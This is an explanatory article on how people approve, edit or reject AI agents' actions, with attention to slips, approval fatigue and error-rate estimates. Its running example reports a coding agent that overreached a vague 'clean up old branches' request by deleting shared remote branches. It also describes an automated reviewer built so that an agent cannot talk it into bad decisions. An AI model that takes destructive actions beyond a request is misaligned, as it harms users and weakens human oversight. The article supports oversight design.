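# Slips, mis-clicks and approval fatigue when people approve or edit AI agents' actions

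## What a person does when an agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software as well as writing text. It can read files, run commands, fill in web forms, send messages and pay for things. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's always-on personal agents, called dots. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its owner has connected. The owner gives it goals and decides what it may do on its own.

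A tool call is one action that an agent asks software to carry out, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software executes it, and a developer can make that software wait for a person first. An approval prompt is the screen that holds the action until a person approves, rejects or edits it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems already in use and found approval of single operations in 15 of them.

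Agents need checking partly because people make vague requests. As Wang and colleagues point out, a request like "fix this bug" leaves much unspecified. The agent guesses the rest, and some guesses lead to overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for. The approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop it. People miss many of these chances, for different reasons that need different remedies.

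### What prompts look like in practice

Coding agents ask for approval most often. Wang and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show dozens of prompts during one job, such as reorganising a program's login code, because it asks each time it writes a file, runs a command or calls an outside service.

Browser agents, which click and type on websites, ask more selectively. When OpenAI announced Operator, its early browser agent, it wrote that the agent should ask before "submitting an order or sending an email" (quoted in Futurism). For the later ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites.

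Personal agents also ask for approval when they run errands or handle money. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Purchases take more steps. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that check for every purchase. Answering a coding agent's prompt, by contrast, usually takes a single keypress.

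### One tool call, from proposal to execution

The running example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapted it from the company's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same program, and it can be local, on the user's machine, or remote, on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic objected that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

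Suppose this command had gone to the user for approval. The model first writes a tool call, which names a tool (here the command line) and supplies its arguments (here the text of the command). The text might be `git push origin --delete old-login old-search`, where the branch names are invented. Git is the program that tracks branches, and `origin` is its usual name for the shared server.

Software then checks the call against a policy. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual page from a company that makes tools for building agents, gives the example of an agent told to archive old sales records and then delete them. The developer has marked reading data as safe, so the call to read data runs at once. The calls to write the archive file and run the deletion query each trigger an interrupt, which halts the call. The software saves the agent's state so that work can resume when the person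 answers.

Next, the user sees the approval prompt. In Anthropic's documentation, a typical Claude Code prompt has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common command-line program), a short description, the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" above a list of answers. For the branches, the description might read "Delete old branches", which would be accurate but leave out whose branches they are, the one fact that matters. The user would have to get that from `push origin` in the command, which looks routine at a glance because programmers mostly use `git push` to upload work.

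Anthropic built an automated reviewer, a model that decides whether an agent's action may run without asking the person. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and its descriptions of tool calls from the reviewer's input so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A person asked for approval sees both the description and the command, and the description is much easier to read.

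### Approve, edit or reject

When a person approves the call, it runs exactly as the agent proposed it. The command deletes the branches from the server and returns its usual output to the agent.

A person who edits an action changes the tool call's arguments before it runs. In LangChain's example, the reviewer corrects the recipient of an email; in the running example, the user might remove one branch name and keep the other. LangChain's software then tells the model that a reviewer replaced its call, shows it the version that ran and instructs it not to issue the original again. The company advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. Developers can also turn editing off. In one LangChain example, a reviewer can approve or reject a database query but not edit it.

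When a person rejects a tool call, the agent skips it. The person can usually add a reason, such as "only the branches on my machine", and the agent can use it to try again.

These answers are harder to tell apart on screen than on paper. Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to Yes or to No. With No, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. With Yes, according to Anthropic, the software runs the action first and passes on the comment after the result. A user who picks Yes and types "but only the local ones" to edit the action therefore approves it unchanged, and the software deletes the remote branches before the agent receives the comment.

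LangChain's software has a similar trap in its fourth answer, "respond", which is meant for cases where the agent has asked the person a question. It passes the person's words to the model as the successful result of a tool. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would treat the refusal as a success. Even a correct rejection can fail if the developer has made an error. If the developer has written a condition for when to pause, the software tests it again on resuming, and if the condition no longer holds, the tool runs despite the rejection.

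### "Always allow" and "don't ask again"

Most prompts also let the user approve more than the action on the screen. The user's choice then either becomes a standing rule, which is a permission set in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole class of actions, or changes how the software handles later actions. The options below come from Anthropic's documentation and from OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

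| Option | What it lets through besides the action on screen | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "Yes, and don't ask again", for a command | Later commands that match a saved pattern | Future sessions anywhere in the same code repository |
| Claude Code: the equivalent option for a file change | Later file changes | Until the session ends |
| Claude Code: "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Later actions that the automated reviewer passes | Until the session ends or the user switches mode |
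| ChatGPT: "Allow low-risk actions" | Later low-risk actions through the same connected account | Until the user changes the setting |
| ChatGPT: "Always allow" | Later supported actions through the same connected account | Until the user changes the setting |

Both companies restrict these shortcuts. OpenAI withholds "Always allow" from actions that need extra safety review, and Anthropic offers "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. But users may not understand how much a pattern covers even when they can see it. In a Claude Code rule, an asterisk stands for any text. A user tired of confirming uploads might save the rule `git push *`, which would also cover `git push origin --delete` under the documented matching rules. The agent could then delete shared branches weeks later without a prompt. Wang and colleagues complain more generally that "always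 allow" silently expands what the agent may do.

Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to the automated reviewer by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on several plans, and according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now applies to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users who want to review most file edits, commands and network requests themselves now have to choose Manual mode. Even in auto mode, a standing "ask" rule still brings up a prompt.

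### Four ways to approve the wrong thing

In the earlier example, the user has a deletion command on the screen. There are four ordinary ways the command could run even though the user never wanted those branches deleted.

The user may have made a slip, which means carrying out a right intention wrongly, such as meaning to reject and pressing approve. A slip can also be a stray keypress, as when a prompt appears while someone is typing a message and their next Enter lands on Yes. Slips are easier when the same keys do different things at different times. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally takes the user out of plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes without making them. While the prompt to approve a plan is open, the same keys approve the plan, so Anthropic tells users to press Esc first. In an earlier version, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field of a prompt for a file change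 approved the action for the rest of the session and, according to Anthropic, discarded the comment, which could have been a half-typed objection.

A lapse is a forgotten step or intention. For example, the user sees `origin` and decides to ask a colleague whether anyone still needs the branches, but then takes a phone call, comes back to the waiting prompt and approves it. The user's judgement was sound and they pressed the key they meant to press, but they forgot to ask the colleague first.

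Or the user may have approved the prompt without reading it, because it was the thirtieth of the afternoon, the earlier ones had all been harmless, and the user wanted to get on with the work. This user meant to press Yes and didn't forget anything, but never formed a view about the branches. Anthropic attributes such approvals to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more and more prompts.

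Finally, the user may have read the prompt carefully and still made a mistake, which in the study of human error means correctly carrying out a wrong intention. Perhaps the user thought `origin` was a folder on the laptop, or knew the branches were shared but believed nobody was using them. More attention might have prevented the misreading of `origin`, but it would have done little to correct the belief that the branches were unused, because the prompt names the branches but doesn't show who last worked on them.

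The software's log records the same "Yes" whatever the cause, so someone has to watch the person, ask them afterwards or run an experiment to tell the causes apart. The right fix depends on the cause. Moving the Yes and No buttons further apart may prevent some slips, but it won't help a person who has stopped reading the requests.

### Counting the errors, and what they cost

Two measures recur in the evidence on approval prompts. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people approve, whether the actions are good or bad. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unwanted actions that people stop.

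The approval rate depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful as well as on how well the person checks, so a high rate can come from careless review or from an agent that seldom errs. Suppose that 3 prompts in 100 propose something harmful. A person who rejects exactly those three has an approval rate of 97 percent and a catch rate of 100 percent. A person who approves those three and rejects three harmless ones has the same approval rate but a catch rate of zero.

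How often people catch dangerous commands can't be worked out from how often they approve prompts. Anthropic has published both rates for Claude Code. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and in a separate experiment, paid testers caught 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands.

The catch rate also leaves out the opposite error, rejecting an action that the user would have wanted. The two errors cause different kinds of harm. The harm from a wrong approval depends on the action and on whether anyone can undo it. To compare agent sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace, which is easy to reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Losing the shared branches would score low if a colleague still had copies, and much higher if the server held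 the only ones.

A wrong rejection mostly causes delay. Anthropic says that when the automated reviewer blocks a harmless action, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another route. A person's refusal can cause a longer delay, because if the user selects No without a comment, Claude Code generally stops work until it gets a new instruction. Some delays do real damage, for instance when the action was a payment due that day. More often the delay matters little, as with the old branches, which the user can still delete tomorrow.

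## Why people press the wrong button or stop reading

Psychologists learned much of what they know about slips by collecting examples from everyday life. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 slips, about 200 from his own collection. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Another picked up the office phone and shouted "Come in" at it. Both intended the right action but did something else, and Norman developed a theory of skilled action to explain how that happens.

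On this theory, people don't consciously direct every movement of a practised routine. An intention such as driving home activates many smaller learned routines, and each runs when the situation looks enough like its usual trigger. Suppose the driver wants to stop at a fish shop just off the usual route. The detour is a weak new routine that has to be active at one particular junction. If the driver is thinking about something else at that moment, the familiar routine continues and the driver goes straight home. People who answer dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon soon develop a routine for answering them as well.

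### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied control rooms, distinguished three levels of behaviour by how much thought they take in his 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, and the person "looks rather than sees". In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits and the person has to work out what is going on.

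People can treat the same information as a cue for a stored rule, which Rasmussen calls a sign, or reason with it, which makes it a symbol. His example comes from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. An operator told Congress that he had interpreted a high reading according to the emergency procedure. The designers had written that procedure for the accidents they expected, which did not include this one.

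A user can make an error at any of the three levels when approving or rejecting the command from the running example, `git push origin --delete old-login old-search`. One user means to press No but presses Yes, which is a skill-level error. Another sees `git push`, takes it as a sign of a routine upload and approves it as usual, which is a rule-based mistake. A third reads `--delete`, thinks about who might need the branches and wrongly concludes that nobody does, which is a knowledge-based mistake. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason assigned slips and lapses to the skill level and mistakes to the other two. He built his model on Rasmussen's (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026).

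Norman writes in *The Design of Everyday Things* that novices are more prone to mistakes and experts to slips, because experts act with less conscious attention. A new user of a coding agent may not understand the command they are asked to approve. Someone with a year's experience probably would, but may press the key before thinking about it.

### Slips at the prompt and in the edit field

A capture slip happens when two sequences start the same way and the person drifts into the more practised one. Norman gives an example from William James, in which absent-minded people go to the bedroom to change for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety* describes someone using the text editor vi who means only to save a file with `:w` but types the more familiar `:wq`, which also closes the program. An approval prompt might open with Yes already selected,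 so that the user can approve by pressing Enter but must first move down the list to reject. After thirty approvals, a user who has decided to reject the thirty-first request may still press Enter. Similarly, someone who usually corrects the date on an agent's calendar invitations and then presses Send may do only that on the day they also meant to remove a guest.

People make mode errors when they are wrong about what state a device is in. Norman describes an Airbus whose pilots entered 3.3 to get a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute instead of the roughly 800 that angle required, and the confusion contributed to a fatal crash. Claude Code's Shift+Tab can cause a milder error of this kind because it leaves plan mode at one moment and approves the plan at another. Auto mode can too. A user who believes the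 agent is in Manual mode may type a loose instruction, expecting a prompt before anything runs, and the software then carries out a deletion that the automated reviewer has passed. When someone edits a payment, the mode might be the currency. Norman imagines sending $1,000 to a Korean account, which is about 1,000,000 won, and typing the won figure into the dollar field.

In the third kind of slip, which Norman calls a description-similarity slip, the person does the right thing to the wrong object. A former student of Norman's came home from jogging and threw his sweaty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Norman explains that the student's mental description of the target, perhaps "a large enough container", was too loose. He expects more of these slips when the objects have more in common and when more of them are present at once. A programmer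 running agents in several windows sees near-identical prompts in all of them and can easily approve the one in the wrong window. In the edit field, the user might mean to remove `old-search` from the deletion command but remove `old-login` instead.

People also forget what they meant to do. Norman classed this as a slip in 1981, but it is now usually called a lapse. One of his informants stared into the refrigerator, wondering why. Interruptions are the usual cause. Suppose an agent drafts a refund request with the wrong recipient and the wrong amount. The user corrects the recipient, answers the phone, comes back to a draft that looks finished and sends it with the wrong amount. People also sometimes think of an action and then proceed as if they had done it. Norman reports a person who thought of typing the character that deletes a line, never typed it, and carried on as if the line were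 gone. He also notes that omissions are harder to detect than wrong actions.

Things in view can also trigger the wrong action. A man was standing in front of a room he was assigning to a visitor and wanted to call his secretary to tell her the room number. He dialled the room number instead of hers. Similarly, an approver correcting an amount could mistakenly copy the invoice number beside it.

People catch many of their own slips, but only if they compare what they did with what they wanted, and at the right level of detail. Norman tells of a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror, said "window", and kept repeating the request more clearly. The driver was checking the pronunciation and missed that the word was wrong. Someone who presses Yes by accident may see no sign of the error, because the key worked and the agent carried on as usual. Unnoticed errors rarely appear in researchers'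 collections. *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, and diarists can record only what they eventually noticed. Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection because observers are selective, and thought that accurate figures would probably require filming people for long stretches and reviewing the tapes.

### Why "Are you sure?" catches so little

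Norman argues that confirmation prompts can fail to catch mistakes because they appear right after the request. Someone who has just asked to delete a file is sure they want to delete one, so they think about the deletion and don't check again which file they chose. Norman illustrates this with a standard joke about a person who tells a computer to delete "my most important file", confirms twice, and only then realises what they have deleted.

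Two of Norman's own examples show how expecting a dialog box affects whether it catches a mistake. In the first, he means to type a capital W but presses Command instead of Shift, and Command-W is the shortcut for closing the window. He expected a letter, so the dialog box surprises him and he cancels. In the second, he has finished with some temporary notes and decides to close them without saving, but a different window is active. This time he expects the box, accepts it without reading it and loses work he wanted to keep.

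A confirmation helps when the person didn't mean to start anything, because they realize something is wrong when it appears. It helps much less when they meant to act but chose the wrong object. At an approval prompt, a second box might help a user who accidentally pressed Enter on Yes while typing a message, unless their next keystroke dismisses that box too. It would do little for the user who mistook the remote branches for local ones.

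Jef Raskin, the interface designer who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued more broadly that clicking OK becomes a habit, so when an action does call for second thoughts, the person has already clicked (summarised in van Rossum, 2005, *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*). The Raskin Center explains his reasoning through the "locus of attention". People can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, and someone in the middle of a job is attending to the job. Adding a second question doesn't help, because clicking Yes twice can become a single habit. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* concludes that software should let people reverse an action afterwards, which works for a closed document but not for a message someone has already read.

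Van Rossum thinks there are good arguments against the extreme form of Raskin's view, and Norman's Command+W case is one. People also have little chance to form a habit around a box that seldom appears. Norman would have the box show both the action and its object prominently, so that people can see at a glance the part that could be wrong.

In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert using software that had the same screens, wording and confirmation sequence for drills and real alerts, according to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020). One employee could both issue an alert and confirm it. The employee said he meant to send a real alert, which would make his error a mistake rather than a slip. But someone who intended to run a drill would have seen the same confirmation and could just as easily have sent a real alert by accident.

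### Habituation and falling vigilance

Habit and habituation often occur together but are different. A habit is a practised response, in this case pressing Enter. Habituation is a weakening response to something seen many times, so people take in less and less of the prompt.

People who review agents' code may also become habituated over a longer period. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), repeat reviewers approved 27.9 percent of agents' code in their earliest reviews and 42.4 percent in their latest, while their requests for changes fell by half. They may have checked less carefully, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned what they could safely skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the possibility that someone who keeps clicking "allow" simply needs to keep the work moving.

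People also become less vigilant when almost nothing happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention to a source of rare events for more than about half an hour. This finding applies most directly to arrangements like the ChatGPT agent's watch mode, where the user supervises a browser that rarely does anything wrong. It applies less to approval prompts, which stop the agent, so the user doesn't have to spot them. But Bainbridge also observed that making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing Yes demands even less than copying a number, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the user reads the prompt.

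Bainbridge's larger argument concerned the work automation leaves for people. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the remaining tasks and the job of checking the machine. Unused skills decay, so the operator is out of practice when an emergency calls for unusual skill. Checking is an even worse problem. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and takes more into account, a person can't verify each one as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She was writing about process plants and flight decks, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three later areas of technology and found the same ironies.

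Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce more steps than users can properly review, and that users have to check those steps for safety while trying to get a job done. People mostly make routine decisions with fast, automatic thinking, and they don't easily switch to slower thinking partway through a task. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence for this loss of skill comes from activities such as essay writing, which are very different from approving a command.

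### Why rare danger pushes people towards Yes

Even an alert person has a reason to approve nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, makes this reason precise. It separates a person's ability to tell bad actions from good ones from their willingness to reject an action, whereas a catch rate combines the two.

Suppose each prompt gives the user some impression of danger. Harmless prompts average 0 on this scale and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful prompts vary just as much around a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the user's sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well they can tell the two kinds apart. The criterion is the level of apparent danger at which the user starts to reject. A user who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should put it at

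criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts, multiplied by the cost of a wrong rejection and divided by the cost of a wrong approval.

If d′ is 1.5, 3 in every 100 prompts are harmful, and the two errors are equally bad, then β is 97/3, or about 32, and the criterion is 3.07. The average harmful prompt scores only 1.5, so most harmful prompts fall well below the criterion. The table varies one assumption at a time, using invented numbers.

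| Harmful prompts | Cost of a wrong approval, compared with a wrong rejection | d′ | Best criterion | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | Equal | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 3 in 100 | Equal | 1.5 | 3.07 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 3 in 100 | Ten times as high | 1.5 | 1.53 | 49% | 6% |
| 3 in 100 | Equal | 3.0 | 2.66 | 63% | 0.4% |

The user's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in the first two rows. Only the proportion of harmful prompts changes, and the catch rate falls from 77 to 6 percent. Over 1,000 prompts, the user in the second row makes about 29 errors, nearly all of them approvals of harmful prompts. Returning to the criterion in the first row would catch 23 of the 30 harmful prompts but wrongly reject about 220 safe ones. Approving everything unread would produce 30 errors, about one more than the user makes by reading carefully.

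That calculation treats a deleted database and a moment's delay as equally bad, and the third row shows how much their relative severity matters. But users feel the delay every time, while they feel the damage rarely, later, and sometimes through a colleague who has to deal with it. They also don't solve the equation. They probably drift towards its answer over a long run of harmless prompts, from which they learn more about how rare bad actions are than about how much harm a bad one can do.

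Urging people to be careful lowers the criterion, so they catch more harmful actions but also block more good ones. Higher sensitivity, as in the last row, lets them catch more harmful actions without blocking more good ones, and it can come from a prompt that shows whose branches the agent is about to delete. Another option is to plant fake dangerous prompts so that people see dangerous prompts less rarely. Bainbridge considered the equivalent for industrial plants and advised against it, because operators would stop trusting a system that seemed to fail more often.

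The theory also shows that a catch rate alone doesn't measure how well people can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. If they had also rejected 13.6 percent of the harmless commands, their sensitivity would have been zero, the same as for someone who doesn't read the commands. If they had rejected only 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, it would have been about 1.5, which would mean they could often tell the difference but rejected a command only when they had strong evidence against it.

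### Approvers are checking someone else's action

Norman's theory starts with a person who intends an action and then carries it out, but someone who approves an agent's tool call never planned that action. They have a general goal, such as tidying up old branches, and see a specific command that more or less fits it. People spot a slip by noticing that what they did differs from what they intended, and here the intention is often too vague for them to notice a difference.

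Many wrong approvals aren't slips. Norman expressly left errors of judgement out of his 1981 classification of slips. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group approved 40.3 percent of the overreach actions that reached them as prompts. People are unlikely to press the wrong button four times in ten, so in most of those cases they must have misjudged the prompt or not read it.

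People misjudge agents' actions partly because they lack context. Bainbridge describes how operators of manual plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, because they needed that background to make sound decisions. Someone approving a tool call may have been reading email when the prompt appeared, and sees only one command and a short description.

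The theory also fits badly when people knowingly leave prompts unread. Norman distinguishes deliberate violations from errors, and says that in many industries the work would never get done if operators obeyed every procedure. A user who skips the text to meet a deadline is taking a risk on purpose, like a worker who props open a fire door. Training that user to recognise dangerous commands won't help much if the deadline stays the same.

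Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that research on mode errors grew out of studies of trained operators using machines with fixed functions. People, often untrained, now give agents open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They may slip less often than experts but misunderstand more often.

The older theory fits editing best. A person who retypes an amount, picks a different recipient or deletes a branch name from a command is again carrying out their own intention, so they can make any of the slips in Norman's catalogue. They can also correct one field but miss the agent's error in the next and send it.

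## How often people mis-press, mistype and miss errors when checking

Engineers who assess nuclear plants need to know how often operators make slips, because turning the wrong switch can be as dangerous as a broken pump. The best-known estimates are in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. In their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst splits a job into small steps and looks up each step's human error probability, the chance that a person gets it wrong on a single attempt, then adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

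### Pressing the wrong control in a nuclear plant

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) uses the handbook to analyse how operators would respond to a small leak of reactor coolant. These are some of the handbook figures it uses.

| Error | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 1 in 10,000 |
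| Choosing the wrong control from a clearly arranged group | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a digital display | 1 in 1,000 |
| Choosing the wrong control when similar ones differ only in their labels | 3 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a dial | 3 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a graph | 1 in 100 |
| Skipping a step in a long written procedure that has no tick boxes | 1 in 100 |

No row covers approval prompts. The closest is probably the row for similar controls, since Yes and No often sit in the same list and differ only in wording. That would mean 3 wrong presses in 1,000. Slips at that rate would account for almost none of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers let through.

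Bell and Swain write that operators turn a two-position switch the wrong way so rarely that an analyst could treat the probability as zero. They still assign it a small probability because someone may have left the switch in the wrong position earlier. An approval prompt has a similar weakness if the initially highlighted answer varies between prompts.

All of these numbers are rough. Most have an error factor of 3, so the estimate of 3 in 1,000 means a range of 1 to 9 in 1,000, and the authors set that range by judgement. They had few records of operators' errors and mostly extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The figures also assume qualified staff with at least six months' experience and no emergency. Analysts using the method mainly ask whether an operator carries out an instruction correctly, and only occasionally consider actions that nobody called for, such as a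 stray press of Enter. The table therefore probably understates slips at a prompt that can appear at any moment.

### Adjusting a rate for hurry, bad screens and repetition

Bell and Swain estimate that moderately high stress doubles the probability of error on a single well-defined step and multiplies it by five for work that involves tracking several things at once. Answering one prompt is a single step, while supervising agents in four windows is closer to the second kind of work. Bell and Swain also estimate that when ten alarms are sounding, an operator has a 5 percent chance of failing to respond to any particular one.

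The method also accounts for one error making another more likely, which engineers call dependence. For errors that are rare on their own, Bell and Swain put the chance of a second error after a first at 5 percent when the two are weakly linked, 15 percent when the link is moderate and 50 percent when it is strong. In their example, one operator works the control panel while a colleague, busy directing someone else by telephone, is supposed to catch errors. Bell and Swain judge that the colleague will mostly trust the operator and catch only about half of the errors. A person who approves an agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it is in much the same position, because any error in the description carries over into the check.

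A British method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), covers a longer list of conditions. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a base error probability, and then multiplies:

error probability = base × [(M₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

Each M is the largest factor by which one condition can multiply the error rate, and each p is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully that condition applies. For time pressure, M is about 11. If the analyst decides that time pressure half applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 6.

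Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked these maximums against later research. Their maximums are 17 for an unfamiliar task, 4 for distraction, 2.4 for working at the worst time of day (around three in the morning) and 1.4 for boredom. They raised the figure for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They assessed about 25,000 papers, but only 180 met their standards, and very few of those dealt with display consistency. The figure for inconsistent displays, which matters most for approval prompts, is therefore among the less certain ones.

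The choice of base error rate matters as much as the multipliers. An approval prompt could fit either of two task types in Williams's original table. The table gives 2 percent for a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, and 9 percent for a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention.

### A worked example for one click

Suppose the user has decided to reject the command that deletes shared branches and now has to press No. SPAR-H, a simpler method whose worksheets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses in training, separates working out what to do from doing it. The calculation for pressing No is as follows.

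| Condition | Multiplier | Chance of pressing Yes by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | none | 0.1% |
| Barely enough time to answer | 10 | 1% |
| Poorly designed screen as well | 10 | 10% |
| Tired user as well | 5 | 33% |

Multiplying straight through would give 50 percent in the last row. Once three or more conditions make things worse, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the answer from going above 100 percent:

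error probability = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here N is the starting probability, 0.001, and C is the product of the multipliers, 500. The result is 0.5/1.499, or about 33 percent. The worksheet has no line for repetition. HEART's full multiplier for boredom would raise the 10 percent in the third row to 14 percent.

The multipliers are coarse steps meant for control-room work, and combining them exaggerates how often people press the wrong key on a keyboard. A tired programmer in a hurry doesn't do so one time in three, even on a bad screen. The first two rows, 0.1 and 1 percent, are more believable.

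The same SPAR-H worksheet is more informative about the decision before the click. It starts the chance of a wrong judgement at 1 percent, ten times the chance of a wrong action, and multiplies it by 50 if the display is misleading or leaves out necessary information. An analyst who applied that multiplier to the description "Delete old branches" would put the chance of a wrong judgement at 50 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a slip of the finger under ordinary conditions. Neither number comes from measuring approval prompts, but the gap between them suggests checking what the prompt shows before changing its button layout.

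### Touch targets

Pointing experiments give higher error rates than the nuclear handbook, partly because of how researchers run them. They commonly ask people to move as fast as they can while missing about 4 percent of the targets, and adjust the results to that rate. Most misses also land on empty space. At an approval prompt, a near miss does harm only if it lands on the opposite answer.

Larger touch targets reduce mis-taps only up to a point. Parhi, Karlson and Bederson (2006), in *Target size study for one-handed thumb use on small touchscreen devices*, had people hold a handheld computer in one hand and tap with the thumb. For single taps, error rates did not differ significantly among targets of 9.6 millimetres or more. For a series of taps, as in entering a number, the threshold was 7.7 millimetres. Making approval buttons wider than a centimetre would probably prevent few additional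 mis-taps.

### Typing numbers, and errors of a factor of ten

When people edit an agent's action, they often retype an amount, a date or an account number. Swain and Guttmann treat errors in writing down a number of up to three digits as negligible, and estimate an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per digit for longer numbers. At that rate, a person copying a ten-digit account number would get it wrong about 1 time in 100.

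Direct measurements are scarce. Many medical devices log only the final value, not the keys pressed, so researchers have relied on simulations and on experiments that provoke errors.

In *Reducing number entry errors*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) focus on "out by 10" errors, which people make by mistyping a decimal point or a zero. Such an error can turn a $1,000 refund into $10,000, and in drug delivery it can kill. They found that few systems try to detect these errors. Using a model of how people mistype, they calculated that better handling of badly formed numbers could halve the probability of these errors.

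Software can even cause an error when someone notices a slip and takes a sensible step to fix it. Suppose someone entering 1.5 presses the decimal point twice, notices, and presses delete once. If the device ignored the extra point, delete removes the only one it had stored, and pressing 5 then produces 15, ten times the intended number. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, compared designs by simulating large numbers of entries with random keying errors. Many widely used designs caused errors that better ones avoided.

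The layout of the controls also affects whether people notice their errors. In *Number entry interfaces and their effects on error detection*, Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2011) tracked people's eyes as they entered numbers. Those using a numeric keypad looked at the display less, and left more errors uncorrected, than those who raised and lowered the value with arrow buttons. People using the arrows have to watch the number change, so they check it as they go. Someone typing into an agent's payment form is usually more like the keypad users, looking at the keys or at the invoice they are copying.

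A person can look carefully at a number and still not see its real value. Thimbleby and Cairns show a spreadsheet in which one cell displays 3.1 but stores it as text, so the software counts it as zero in the total. Another cell displays 23 but holds 995. Excel's tool for tracing which cells feed a total marks the ignored cell as if it counted. A user approving a spreadsheet an agent prepared could read every displayed figure and still miss both errors.

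### Looking over a form against typing it again

A person who approves a form that an agent has filled in is doing what researchers call visual checking, or comparing entries with their source by eye. In double entry, the person types everything a second time and software flags any difference between the two versions. A typing error goes unflagged only if the person makes the same one twice. If each attempt at a field has an independent 1 percent chance of error, both attempts will be wrong in about 1 field in 10,000, and usually in different ways, which the software would flag.

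In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. The students who checked visually left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who made no check. Automatic limits would have helped little, because only 0.06 percent of the errors were blanks or out-of-range values.

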